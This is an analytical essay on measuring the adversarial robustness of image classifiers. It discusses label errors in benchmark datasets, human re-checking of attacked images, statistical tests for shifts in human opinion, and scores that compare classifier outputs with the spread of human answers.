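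The intervals account for sampling error but not for the volunteer's mistakes. The volunteer accepted four of 14 control images that had a wrong label. Correcting for this raises the estimate for ImageNet-Hard's other sources to 57% (40–90%) and for ImageNet-A to 14% (7–25%). The uncorrected 10% estimate for ImageNet-A also excludes 60 of the 200 images, which the volunteer marked as unclear. Including them would put the share between 7%, if all 60 labels are correct, and 37%, if all are wrong.

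ImageNet-A therefore does not have a clearly higher share of wrong labels than ImageNet's 11.1%, even though its makers chose images that a classifier got wrong. Their final selection by hand probably kept the share down. When Guo applied part of the original screen to ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, without selecting by hand, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24%.

Volkov and colleagues estimated label errors in six derived tests without relabelling any of them. They took the images on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer. For ImageNet photographs of ImageNet-A's classes, this shared answer was wrong 2.57% of the time according to ReImageNet. In ImageNet-A, it differed from the stored label for 14.80% of 3,541 images. Volkov and colleagues attribute the excess to wrong labels, which gives

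$$(0.1480 - 0.0257) \times 3{,}541 \approx 433$$

images, or 5.8% of ImageNet-A. The same calculation gives 5.6% for ImageNet-Sketch, 4.4% for ImageNet-V2, and between 1.5% and 2.3% for ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and CounterAnimal.

They call these figures lower bounds because the figures exclude wrong labels on images where the two models disagree. That holds only if the models share mistakes no more often on the derived test than on ImageNet. ImageNet-A's photographs were chosen because a classifier failed on them, so shared mistakes may well be more common there, and the method would then count some of them as wrong labels. ImageNet-V2 gives some reassurance, because a human relabelling that Guo used found 11.9% of its labels wrong, above the bound of 4.4%.

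### Admitting only clear images

The bird-or-bicycle contest that Brown and colleagues proposed has the strictest admission rule. At least three judges say whether each picture contains a bird and whether it contains a bicycle. Every judge must answer "definitely yes" for one and "definitely no" for the other, where "definitely" means confident that no other judge would disagree. The largest bird or bicycle must fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and it can't be a toy or a painting. The same rule applies to clean images and to the attackers' pictures, which the judges see only after submission.

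A defence may also answer "abstain", but a single confident mistake defeats it. To rule out a defence that always abstains, the organisers require correct answers on at least 80% of a hidden set of clean images. A defence may still abstain on every attacked image, so it could win by detecting tampering without being able to tell what the picture shows. That may be good enough for a system that can ask a person for help, but abstaining earns no credit under robust accuracy.

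A tester can also avoid some disputes by choosing classes that people don't confuse. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes an attack that overlays photographs with geometric patterns. To check that people could still recognise the objects, the researchers used ImageNette, which consists of ten visually distinct ImageNet classes. Six people classified 25 images at each level of difficulty, and their average accuracy stayed above 93%. The average doesn't show whether the errors were spread across many images or concentrated on one or two that hardly anyone could recognise. The result is also little evidence of how people would perform on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where much of the task is telling similar classes apart.

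### Aiming at a clearly different class

Another remedy is to keep all the images but restrict what counts as a successful attack. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular class that the tester chose in advance.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) notes that ImageNet has so many similar classes that untargeted attacks often produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as one breed of sled dog for another. The paper proposes an attack that instead aims for the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability for the clean image, so a dog might be misclassified as an airplane.

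Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, counted how often attacks change a classifier's answer to a similar class. They started with 19,025 photographs that seven classifiers all labelled correctly, designed attacks against one classifier, and tested the altered images on the others. In 71% of the 289,244 successful attacks, the fooled classifier's new answer was among its top five for the clean photograph. When the photograph showed a member of the dog family, which has 130 classes, the new answer was another class in that family 85% of the time.

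The attacks were strong, with a budget of up to 38/255 in one of the two methods, so the rates may differ for smaller changes. Predicting a similar class can still be a real error, such as calling a husky a poodle when people can easily tell them apart. Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether such an error should count as much as a misread road sign. The answer depends on what the classifier is for.

The way a target class is chosen affects how often it resembles the true class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) distinguishes between a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class to reach and the hardest. For an image of a dog, a random target still has a 13% chance of being another member of the dog family (129 of the other 999 classes). Reporting results for the easiest target would presumably bring back most of the similar classes as targets.

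If the attack's target class is very different from what the image shows, the tester doesn't need to decide exactly which label is correct, only check that the target isn't in the picture. For example, if an attack makes a classifier call a delivery van a frog, the classifier is wrong whether the van counts as a truck or an automobile, provided that people still see a van.

A target class very different from the true one is usually harder to reach, so the classifier scores higher than it would under an untargeted attack with the same budget. The test also ignores some confusions that matter in practice, such as mistaking a venomous snake for a harmless one.

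### How many people a filter needs

Many testers will want to keep an existing dataset and drop only its disputed images. Keeping every image on which a small panel agrees can let disputed images through, because a few people can easily agree by chance. If one person in five would give a different answer, five people will all give the majority answer with probability $0.8^5$, or 33%. The table shows the corresponding figures for other panels.

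| People asked | 5% would differ | 10% would differ | 20% would differ | 40% would differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 73% | 51% | 22% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 36% | 12% | 1% | under 0.1% |

A panel of five still helps, though it doesn't remove every disputed image. In the earlier example, suppose that one person in five would label each disputed image differently from the rest, and that people click the wrong answer on clear images 2% of the time. Requiring five matching votes cuts the disputed share of the test set from 10% to about 4%. If the attacks succeed at the same rates as before, the share of successes that come from disputed images drops from 25% to 11%.

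The bird-or-bicycle contest screens pictures more strictly than the first row suggests, because it excludes a picture if any one of the three judges expresses doubt. If the judges were forced to choose a class, all three may choose the same one even if each thinks two classes are equally likely.

With a large panel, requiring unanimity discards too many clear images because people occasionally slip, so a vote-share threshold works better. With 51 votes per image, a tester could keep images on which no more than four people differ from the majority. If people slip on 2% of votes, this keeps nearly all clear images. It also keeps fewer than 2% of the images on which one person in five would differ, but 41% of those on which one in ten would. No threshold completely separates clear images from disputed ones, so the tester has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate.

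### What filtering removes

Filtering changes the difficulty of the test as well as the quality of its labels. A photograph is about as easy to classify as it can be when an unobstructed object fills half of it. Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles partly because existing classifiers could already label every ordinary test image correctly. Easy images suit a contest to find out whether any classifier can avoid confident mistakes altogether. But a classifier that passes might still fail on a bicycle half hidden behind a car, which people would easily recognise.

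Guo's data show how much a strict filter can discard. Guo started with the photographs that most of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept only those that both ReImageNet and ReaL confirmed as having one correct label. Guo then tested 36 other classifiers on the remaining photographs. These classifiers averaged 79% accuracy on the whole validation set.

| Classifiers that had to fail | Photographs before filtering | Average accuracy | Photographs after filtering | Average accuracy |
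|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 40 of 66 | 7,303 | 28% | 694 | 50% |
| at least 50 of 66 | 5,735 | 22% | 444 | 44% |
| all 66 | 1,892 | 7% | 41 | 25% |

The filtered sets are small but still much harder than ordinary ImageNet photographs, so a test can remain difficult after its labels are checked. In the middle row, roughly 3,300 of the 5,735 photographs had a correct label according to ReImageNet, but only 444 passed the filter. Most of the other correctly labeled photographs presumably showed several objects or had a label that was wrong according to ReaL. The filter also moved some classifiers by up to eight places in the ranking, and by up to 13 with the strictest screen, although a ranking based on 41 photographs is bound to be unstable.

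On CIFAR-10, a filter based on human agreement mainly removes images near class boundaries. This hides both excusable errors on those images, such as classifying a van as "automobile", and inexcusable ones, such as classifying it as "frog".

Removing disputed images can also hide differences between classifiers. Suppose attacks succeed against two classifiers on 20% of the clear images, but on 60% of the disputed images for one and 30% for the other. If 10% of the images are disputed, the attacks succeed on 24% of all images for the first classifier and 21% for the second. After filtering, both rates are 20%, so the two appear equally robust. The second may handle difficult images better, or its answers may just happen to match the stored labels more often. The tester has to look at the removed images to find out.

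Choosing images by the classifiers' own success is even riskier. Ozbulak and colleagues started from photographs that all seven classifiers got right, which made sense because they wanted to study changes from right to wrong answers. As a general test set, those photographs would make the seven classifiers look better than they are, because the set leaves out every image that any of them already got wrong. A filter that uses only human answers to the clean images doesn't directly favour a classifier, and the tester can set it before seeing any results.

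Filtering for agreement may also affect classifiers that later train on the filtered data. In *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, Li and Michael (2022) studied a language model trained only on examples that people had written to fool earlier models and that others had checked for agreement. It was about as accurate as a model trained on ordinary examples but more overconfident on ambiguous ones. The two sets of examples also differed in other ways, so the agreement filter may not be the cause.

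Testers can leave disputed images out of the main score without deleting them by reporting robust accuracy separately for clear and disputed images. This keeps failures near class boundaries in the results and shows what share of all failures they make up. The disputed images still need a fairer standard than the dataset's original label.

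## Asking people again after the attack

Screening the clean images removes pictures that people already dispute, but it can't show whether an attack has made a clear horse look like something else. Testers can find that out only by showing people the attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues did this for every CIFAR-10 test image on which their classifier failed.

### Three people and GPT-4 as judges

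Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of each of the 2,629 failures and then the clean version. On a web form, they chose from the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. To prevent a familiar dispute, the instructions defined "automobile" to include sedans and SUVs and "truck" to mean only big trucks, with pickup trucks in neither class. GPT-4 judged the attacked images under similar instructions.

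The published averages imply that a typical judge on the team gave the original label for about 1,675 of the attacked images (64%). GPT-4 did so for 1,160 (44%).

Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four judges gave its original label, or if one of the three people gave it with high confidence. One hesitant answer alone was not enough, because it might be a lucky guess. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not.

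About 284 of the invalid images (39%) were deceptive: most people gave the same wrong answer as the classifier. In the published examples, the objects are much clearer in the clean versions, and the attack seems to have added features of a bird, a deer or a dog. In the ambiguous images, people found the object warped or couldn't make it out at all. One judge said the attack sometimes blurred part of the object into the background.

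Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping the invalid images from the test. The classifier is then correct on 7,371 of 9,273 images, which raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. This treats deceptive and ambiguous images alike, but a tester could reasonably separate them. If most people call the attacked picture a dog and the classifier does too, the classifier is right under the error-region definition.

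| Treatment of the 2,629 failures | Correct | Images scored | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all as errors | 7,371 | 10,000 | 73.7% |
| Drop the 727 invalid images | 7,371 | 9,273 | 79.5% |
| Drop the ambiguous images, count the deceptive ones as correct | about 7,655 | about 9,557 | 80.1% |
| Keep only failures for which two of the three people gave the original label | 7,371 | 8,781 to 9,273 | 79.5% to 83.9% |

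Even the most generous of these treatments leaves the classifier wrong on about one image in six.

### How firm the count of 727 is

The last row of the table uses a simple majority of the people instead of the validity rule. Bartoldson and colleagues don't report the result of such a rule, but their averages limit what it could be. On the valid images, the three people together gave about 4,721 correct answers. Each of these images had between one and three correct answers, so at most 492 of them had only one. Under a majority rule, between 727 and about 1,219 images would be invalid.

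The original rule often accepts ambiguous pictures. If four judges can't decide between "cat" and "dog" and each picks one at random, at least two will give the original label 69% of the time, and the picture will count as valid. If they guessed at random among all ten classes, it would pass only 5% of the time.

People misjudged some of the images even without the attack. According to the paper, their average accuracy was "25% lower" on the attacked images than on the clean ones. If this means 25 percentage points, they were right about roughly 89% of the clean images; if it means a quarter lower in relative terms, about 85%. A typical judge therefore missed 300 to 400 of the clean images and about 950 of the attacked ones, so the attack accounts for roughly 60 to 70% of the misses on attacked images. The crowd workers of CIFAR-10H gave the stored label 95% of the time across the whole test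 set, so the classifier's failures evidently included many images that were already hard before the attack.

The failures also include 632 images that the classifier got wrong before any attack, since its clean accuracy was 93.68%. AutoAttack normally skips such images. If it did so here, the judges saw the same picture twice, and the whole loss of accuracy came from the other 1,997 images. An average drop of 25 points across all the failures would then be a drop of about 33 points on those images.

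A tester could separate the two causes by also applying the validity rule to the clean versions. An image that passes before the attack and fails afterwards is good evidence that the attack caused the failure, while one that fails both times may have had a bad label from the start. The 727 images probably include both kinds, but the published averages don't give the proportions.

The judges' situation may have affected their answers too. They knew the images were perturbed, and they belonged to the team whose classifier was being tested. They always saw the attacked version of an image before the clean one, which might have made the clean one easier to recognise or made them reluctant to change their answers. GPT-4 had no stake in the result, but it was much less accurate than the people. Its vote could also make an image count as valid when only one hesitant person had given the original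 label.

### The human score of 90.46%

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate how well people would do on the whole attacked test set. They add the average person's 1,675 correct answers to the classifier's 7,371 and get 9,046 out of 10,000, or 90.46%. This is close to the limit of about 90% that they extrapolate for classifiers. On the valid images alone, the same calculation gives 96.46%.

Nobody labelled the 7,371 images that the classifier got right. The calculation assumes that people would make no mistakes on them, which is why the paper treats 90.46% as an upper bound. If people mislabelled 2% of those images, the figure would fall to 89.0%, and if they mislabelled 5%, it would fall to 86.8%. The 90.46% figure also doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack designed to fool them, because AutoAttack generated these images to fool one particular classifier.

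The unlabelled images also matter for the 79.49%. The validity check removes only images that the classifier got wrong, so it can only raise the score. Some of the classifier's correct answers may also be undeserved, as they were for many of the altered digits in the study by Tramèr and colleagues. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) alters pictures so heavily that people no longer recognise them, but the model's answer stays the same. On CIFAR-10, the attacked model stayed at 100%, while a separate recognition model used as a substitute for people fell to about 49%. A pilot study with five people supported the result.

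AutoAttack doesn't search for pictures like Borji's, so they are presumably much rarer among the 7,371. Even if 5% of those images had become invalid, dropping them too would only lower the score from 79.5% to 78.6%. A tester could check how many are invalid by having people label a few hundred of the 7,371.

Another classifier would need its own check, because AutoAttack may make a horse unrecognisable to people when attacking one classifier but leave it clear when attacking another. Reusing a fixed list of 9,273 images would also slightly favour the original classifier, since its failures determined which images were left out.

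### Support from other studies

Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the attacked images into a public online quiz so that others could add answers. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) adds some informal support. It describes a lecture where the audience saw two pictures that had fooled a classifier under the 8/255 budget. In one of them, the attack had changed the classifier's label from "house" to "road". The audience picked from a short list of classes and chose the same class as the classifier both times. But two selected pictures can't confirm a rate of 727 in 2,629, and a short list that includes the attacker's target makes that answer easier to give.

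The proposal to drop invalid images doesn't seem to have changed how the field ranks classifiers. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for attack tests, still ranked its ImageNet models by plain AutoAttack accuracy in February 2025, when Reznik, Sipper and colleagues selected classifiers from it for *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). Later classifiers may have passed the 73.71%. A new AutoAttack score isn't comparable with the 79.49%, because the two come from different sets of images.

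### Comparing answers before and after

With more people per image, a tester can measure how far the attack moved opinion. Suppose 20 people see a clean picture and 18 say "horse". Another 20 see the attacked version, and 11 say "horse". The majority answer is the same both times, but its share has fallen from 90% to 55%.

Fisher's exact test estimates how easily chance could produce such a difference. Of the 40 answers, 29 were "horse" and 11 were something else. If the attack had no effect, the answers would be the same whichever version each person saw, and only luck would decide which 20 of them came from the clean picture. The probability that $k$ of the "horse" answers fall in the clean group is

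$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{29}{k}\binom{11}{20-k}}{\binom{40}{20}}.$$

This gives a probability of 1.38% for 18 such answers, 0.16% for 19 and less than 0.01% for 20, or about 1.55% in total. An equally large difference in the other direction is just as likely, so the p-value is about 0.03. There is fair evidence that the attack changed opinion, but the size of the change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 57 percentage points. The new majority is also uncertain, because the share of all potential participants who would say "horse" after the attack could be anywhere from 34% to 74%.

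If the same 20 people judge both versions, their answers come in pairs, and the tester should use McNemar's test instead. It ignores everyone who answered the same way twice and checks whether the others switched mostly in one direction, so the result can't be calculated from the totals alone.

| People who switched away from "horse" | People who switched to "horse" | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
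| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.065 |

All three rows fit a fall from 18 to 11, so the tester has to record each person's two answers. Pairing the answers also cancels some differences between people, since someone who calls every four-legged animal a horse will do so twice. But people may remember the first version when they see the second.

A tester can keep anyone from judging both versions of the same image by dividing both the people and the images in half. One group sees clean versions of the first half of the images and attacked versions of the second half, in mixed order, and the other group sees the reverse. A careless person then adds errors to both the clean and the attacked results.

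Any disturbance of the pixels might make a picture harder to recognise, so the tester also needs a control. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes one in which the researchers flipped the attacker's pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped pattern is just as strong and has the same texture, but it no longer lines up with the object. If people make more mistakes with the original pattern than with the flipped one, general disturbance of the pixels can't fully explain the mistakes.

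Three judges are too few for Fisher's test to show a change in a single image. Even if all three say "horse" before the attack and none does afterwards, the p-value is 0.10. The answers Bartoldson and colleagues collected are therefore much better evidence of a general effect than of a change in any particular image. A larger panel needn't cost much. Forty answers for each of the 2,629 images, about 105,000 in total, would cost roughly $790 at the rate Peterson and colleagues paid for CIFAR-10H, excluding platform fees and answers to control images.

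### Testing thousands of images at once

A p-value of 0.03 is weaker evidence when the horse is one of 2,629 pictures tested. If the attack had changed nobody's opinion of any picture, up to 5% of the tests, or about 131, would still give p-values below 0.05 by chance.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each picture then needs a p-value below about 0.00002. With 20 people per version, a picture that began with 18 "horse" answers would have to end with four or fewer. This guards against even one false alarm, but it would miss nearly all the pictures on which opinion moved moderately.

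The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms and limits their expected share among the pictures it flags. The tester sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank $i$ at which

$$p_i \leq 0.05 \times \frac{i}{m},$$

and flags every picture up to that rank. In the long run, at most about 5% of the flagged pictures should be false alarms. The horse, at 0.031, would make the list only if the procedure flagged at least 62% of all the pictures, or around 1,630. So its chances depend on how widespread the attack's effect is.

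Reznik and colleagues used this procedure in a study with ten human judgments on each of 1,008 images, but they applied it to comparisons involving whole classifiers, not to individual images. To measure uncertainty, they repeatedly resampled both the participants and the images. Resampling both matters because each person judged 168 images, so one unusual person affects many results.

The tester can score robustness without reaching a verdict on each picture. They can estimate, with a margin of error, either the average drop in the original label's share of votes or the proportion of pictures where that share falls below some limit. The average drop is easier to estimate because random errors on individual pictures largely cancel out. The proportion needs more care because, with only 20 votes per picture, some shares will fall on the wrong side of the limit by chance.

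A second round of questions helps if the purpose is to remove particular pictures. The tester first asks a few people about every attacked image, then shows the suspicious ones to a larger group of new people. The new answers matter because the first round flags some pictures by chance. If five people happened to get a picture wrong, a smaller share of twenty others will usually get it wrong.

### What a majority vote conceals

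Testers often reduce many people's answers about a picture to the majority class. This loses the most information for unrestricted attacks because, without a limit on pixel changes, people's answers are more likely to change after the attack.

*Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues, 2023) introduces one such attack, ScoreAG. It starts with random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture. At each step, it steers towards a picture that people should assign to the intended class but the classifier gets wrong. It can rework an existing photograph or make a new picture.

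The researchers checked whether the images kept their meaning by asking 60 people on Prolific to label 200 CIFAR-10-sized images. People could answer "Other / I don't know", and they saw the attacked images first so that the clean ones wouldn't influence their answers. An image counted as correct if the most common of the 60 answers was its intended class.

| 50 pictures of each kind | Classifier correct | Majority of people correct |
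|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 98% | 100% |
| Photographs altered by ScoreAG | 2% | 94% |
| New pictures made without an attack | 94% | 94% |
| New pictures made to fool the classifier | 0% | 70% |

Kollovieh and colleagues call the 94% for altered photographs "almost perfect semantic preservation". The attack changed the majority answer for only three of 50 photographs, a difference that could easily be chance (p about 0.24). But the majority answer would be "horse" whether all 60 people said so before and after the attack, or all 60 before and only 31 after. Even if every winning answer had more than half the votes, a score of 94% could mean that the original label's average share of the votes was anywhere between 49% and 97%, so the attack might have barely changed people's answers or might have made nearly every photograph disputed.

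With 60 answers per picture, the researchers could estimate each share to within about 6 points (one standard error), but this precision makes almost no difference to their four percentages. The 94% is a proportion of 50 pictures, so its 95% interval runs from 84% to 98%, and asking 600 people about each picture would hardly narrow it. To estimate more precisely how often the attack changes the majority, they would have needed more pictures.

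The drop for new pictures is too large to dismiss. The label most people chose matched the intended class for 47 of the 50 unattacked pictures and 35 of the 50 attacked ones. The generator sometimes failed without an attack, so the attack probably explains about 24 of the 30 percentage points missing from the attacked set. The researchers also kept only attacked pictures that the classifier got wrong. This may have over-represented pictures that no longer belonged to their intended class, for the same reason that screening for classifier failures over-represents images with wrong labels.

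### Attacks that shift people's choices

The shift in the horse example is invented, but experiments have found that attacks on classifiers can change people's answers. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, people saw each picture only briefly. The attack targeted several classifiers at once and included a simple model of the human retina. People chose the wrong class more often when the picture contained the attack pattern than when it contained the same pattern flipped, even though the correct class was an option. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) puts the loss of accuracy at about 10% with viewing times of 60 to 70 milliseconds.

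Bartoldson and colleagues note that these pictures generally did not fool people who had enough time. They also cite a 2023 study by Veerabadran and others, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, as further evidence that attacks on machines can affect people.

The effect is much larger when the attack targets a robust classifier. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and crab. They designed some of the changes against an ordinary network and others against networks of the same type trained on attacked images. 119 crowd workers saw one picture at a time, for 200 milliseconds each, and chose among the nine classes.

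When the attack targeted a robust network and made the largest changes that the researchers considered small, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original class. Equally large changes designed against the ordinary network had little effect. When the researchers aimed for a particular class, people named it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target class, within the same limit, had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste is unlikely to explain the changed answers.

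Gaziv and colleagues allowed larger changes than attack tests usually do. They measured the total change as a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and set the limit at 30. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in each picture, that is about 20/255 per number, two and a half times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. The altered picture is still much closer to its original than to an unrelated photograph, since two randomly chosen ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. But the 90% figure is weak evidence of what changes limited to 8/255 would do.

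Some pictures in the experiment had answers from only two people. Two answers are enough for an average over many pictures, but not for deciding whether a particular picture is still valid.

Only 11% of the 2,629 failures were deceptive images, which suggests that robust classifiers still do not classify images as people do and that people do not usually share their mistakes. Reznik and colleagues tested this more directly. They used an image generator to make pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked people which of the two answers was right. Each of the four classifiers involved agreed with people about half the time, while the majority answer among the other participants matched a person's answer 85 to 87% of the time.

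The four classifiers had to average 50%, because whenever one member of a pair agreed with a person, the other did not. None of the four did clearly better than the rest, which the design didn't guarantee. The researchers also tested 17 robust classifiers that hadn't been used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, whereas two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. This result doesn't contradict Gaziv and colleagues, because the pictures weren't small alterations of photographs. A robust classifier can be used to find changes that affect people even if many of its class boundaries differ from theirs.

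### When opinion shifts but the majority holds

The attacked horse image is still valid by the majority standard, because 11 of 20 people give it the inherited label. It also meets the condition in *SCOOTER* that the most common answer must stay the same. But the attack has made the image disputed, and screening clean images could not have caught this, since 18 of 20 people agreed before the attack.

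How much this matters depends on the classifier's prediction. Suppose that eight of the nine dissenters chose "dog" and one chose "deer". If the classifier predicts "frog", it is clearly wrong, and the shift in human opinion doesn't excuse the error. If it predicts "dog", it disagrees with the majority but agrees with 40% of the people, nearly all of whom would presumably have said "horse" before the attack. Counting "dog" as a full error, like "frog", ignores a change in the image that people noticed too.

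How long people see the image also matters. If they give the wrong answer after 70 milliseconds and the right one after five seconds, the attack has affected their vision, but the label is still correct for anyone who has time to look. For most tests of a classifier, answers given without a time limit are the better reference. Answers given after a brief view are more relevant if the system is supposed to match what a driver sees at a glance.

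A tester can also require more than a bare majority before calling an image valid. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, required 70% for a new digit. If the old label and any new one both need 70%, the horse, at 55%, qualifies for neither. Too few people still see a horse to count a different answer as a firm error, and too few see a dog to make "dog" the right answer.

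## Scoring a classifier against the spread of human answers

If 55% of people call an attacked picture a horse and 40% call it a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" seems to deserve partial credit. Several scores give it, but in different amounts, and they can rank the same classifiers differently.

Three attacked images show the differences. We assume for now that people give the same answers for these images as for the clean versions.

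| Image | Human answers | Stored label | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | horse 100% | horse | deer |
| 2 | cat 55%, dog 45% | cat | dog |
| 3 | frog 90%, bird 10% | frog | frog |

### Scores that need only the classifier's answer

Let $z_i$ be the attacked version of image $i$, $f(z_i)$ the classifier's answer, $y_i$ the stored label and $N$ the number of images. A statement in square brackets counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Robust accuracy is then

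$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i [f(z_i) = y_i].$$

Only "frog" matches its stored label, so the classifier scores 33%. Scoring this way requires just one label per image, and "dog" for the second image counts no more than "deer" for the first.

Label-set accuracy accepts any class in the image's label set $L_i$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i [f(z_i) \in L_i].$$

If each set includes every class with at least a fifth of the votes, the sets are {horse}, {cat, dog} and {frog}. "Dog" now counts as correct, and the score rises to 67%.

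This score counts real errors as correct if the sets of accepted classes are too large. Suppose one vote out of 51 were enough to put a class in an image's set. If people clicked the wrong name 2% of the time, 64% of perfectly clear images would have at least one wrong class in their sets, and an attack that pushed the classifier to that class would not count as a success. Large sets also raise the score for random guessing, which would reach 30% if every set held three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

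Expected agreement avoids the threshold. It is the probability that the classifier's answer matches that of a randomly chosen person. If $h_i(k)$ is the share of people who give class $k$ to image $i$, it equals

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i\big(f(z_i)\big).$$

The three answers earn 0, 0.45 and 0.90, for an average of 0.45. The tester needs the vote shares, but the classifier still has to give only one answer per image.

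No classifier could reach 100% here, because people disagree with one another. The best strategy is to give the most common answer every time, which earns

$$A_{\max} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_k h_i(k) = \frac{1.00 + 0.55 + 0.90}{3} = 82\%.$$

Dividing 45% by 82% gives 55% of the attainable maximum. A tester could instead divide separately for each image, which gives 0, 0.82 and 1, and then average these ratios to get 61%. The second method weights all images equally, while the first gives clear images more weight because their maximum scores are higher. Both methods are reasonable, but they give different results, so a published score should include its formula.

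A person would not reach the maximum either. Two randomly chosen people would agree about these three images 100%, 50.5% and 82% of the time, an average of 78%. A classifier that always gave the most common answer would score higher than that.

Heavily disputed images reveal little about skill. If people divide evenly between cat and dog, the best expert and a coin toss between the two would both score 50%. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues more generally that when the right answer is very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. The paper estimates the accuracy an expert could expect on six datasets, given how much the answers in each vary. It recommends comparing systems separately at each level of certainty if experts themselves score low. In an attack test, this would mean comparing classifiers mainly on the clearer images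 and using the disputed ones to check for answers that nobody gives.

Expected agreement also scores a label by how many people chose it, whether or not it is correct. If two of fifty people say "ladybug" for the photograph with the ant and the ladybug, that label scores 4%. "Ship" gets the same score for the delivery van, although the ladybug is in its picture and "ship" was an error. For multi-label images, I would rather use a label set.

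### Scores that compare probabilities

All the scores so far are the same for a classifier that gives "frog" a 51% probability and one that gives it 99%. When people split 60–40 on a picture, Singh and colleagues prefer a model with 60% confidence to one with 100%.

The commonest way to reward this is cross-entropy. If $q_i(k)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$ for the attacked image, the cross-entropy is

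$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_k h_i(k)\,\ln q_i(k).$$

A lower cross-entropy is better, and it is lowest when the classifier's probabilities equal the vote shares. That minimum is the entropy of the votes, which is above zero whenever people disagree about the image. Subtracting it gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Singh and colleagues propose as the main measure of success. The two measures rank classifiers identically on the same images. Both need a probability for every class, so neither can be used to test a service that returns only a class name.

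A classifier can improve its cross-entropy just by lowering its confidence. Three classifiers illustrate this on the three example images. The first two give the answers in the table above, one with high confidence and the other with low confidence. The third assigns 10% to every class, so it gives no answer.

| Classifier | Probability of its answer | Probability of each other class | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | Overlap (higher is better) | Jensen–Shannon score (higher is better) |
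|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 91% | 1% | 2.58 | 46% | 54% |
| Hesitant | 19% | 9% | 2.07 | 22% | 38% |
| Flat | 10% | 10% | 2.30 | 17% | 32% |

The confident classifier has the worst cross-entropy of the three, worse even than the one that ignores the picture. Nearly all of its loss comes from the horse and cat classes, which it gave only 1% each. Cross-entropy heavily penalizes giving a small probability to a class that many people chose, and spreading probability evenly avoids that penalty.

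A classifier can hedge against a large cross-entropy penalty without any extra knowledge. Classifiers usually compute probabilities by exponentiating a raw score for each class and dividing by the total. Dividing all the raw scores by about six would make the confident classifier as hesitant as the other one without changing any of its answers. If defences were ranked by cross-entropy, an inventor could improve a defence's rank with one line of code.

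Classifiers already differ in confidence for other reasons. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, analysed a large collection of defended classifiers and found that the robust ones are markedly underconfident. On a clear image of a frog, a robust classifier that gives "frog" 60% has a cross-entropy of 0.51, and an ordinary one that gives it 99% has 0.01, though both are right. After an attack, the same low confidence can improve a classifier's score. A tester can reduce this effect by rescaling every classifier's raw scores by the same method, for instance to minimise cross-entropy on a separate set of clean images, before comparing the classifiers under attack.

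Overlap moves the confident classifier from last place to first, while the hesitant one stays ahead of the flat one. It adds up, class by class, the smaller of the vote share and the classifier's probability:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_k \min\big(h_i(k),\, q_i(k)\big).$$

For the second image, the confident classifier's probabilities overlap with people's votes by 45 points on "dog" and 1 point on "cat", for a total of 46%. The other 54 points would have to move to match the votes. Unlike cross-entropy, overlap has a limited range, so one very bad prediction can't dominate the average. But it penalizes extreme certainty very little, since lowering the probability of "horse" from 1% to one in a million hardly changes the score.

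Taking the smaller of two numbers is the usual way to intersect fuzzy sets, whose members can belong partly. *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (2023) uses fuzzy sets to extend precision and recall to soft labels. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that it finds. If both lists of probabilities add up to 100% and precision and recall use the minimum, they both equal the overlap. In the paper's experiments, the score combining precision and recall ranked systems in the same order as Kullback–Leibler divergence did, so disagreements like the one in my example may not be common.

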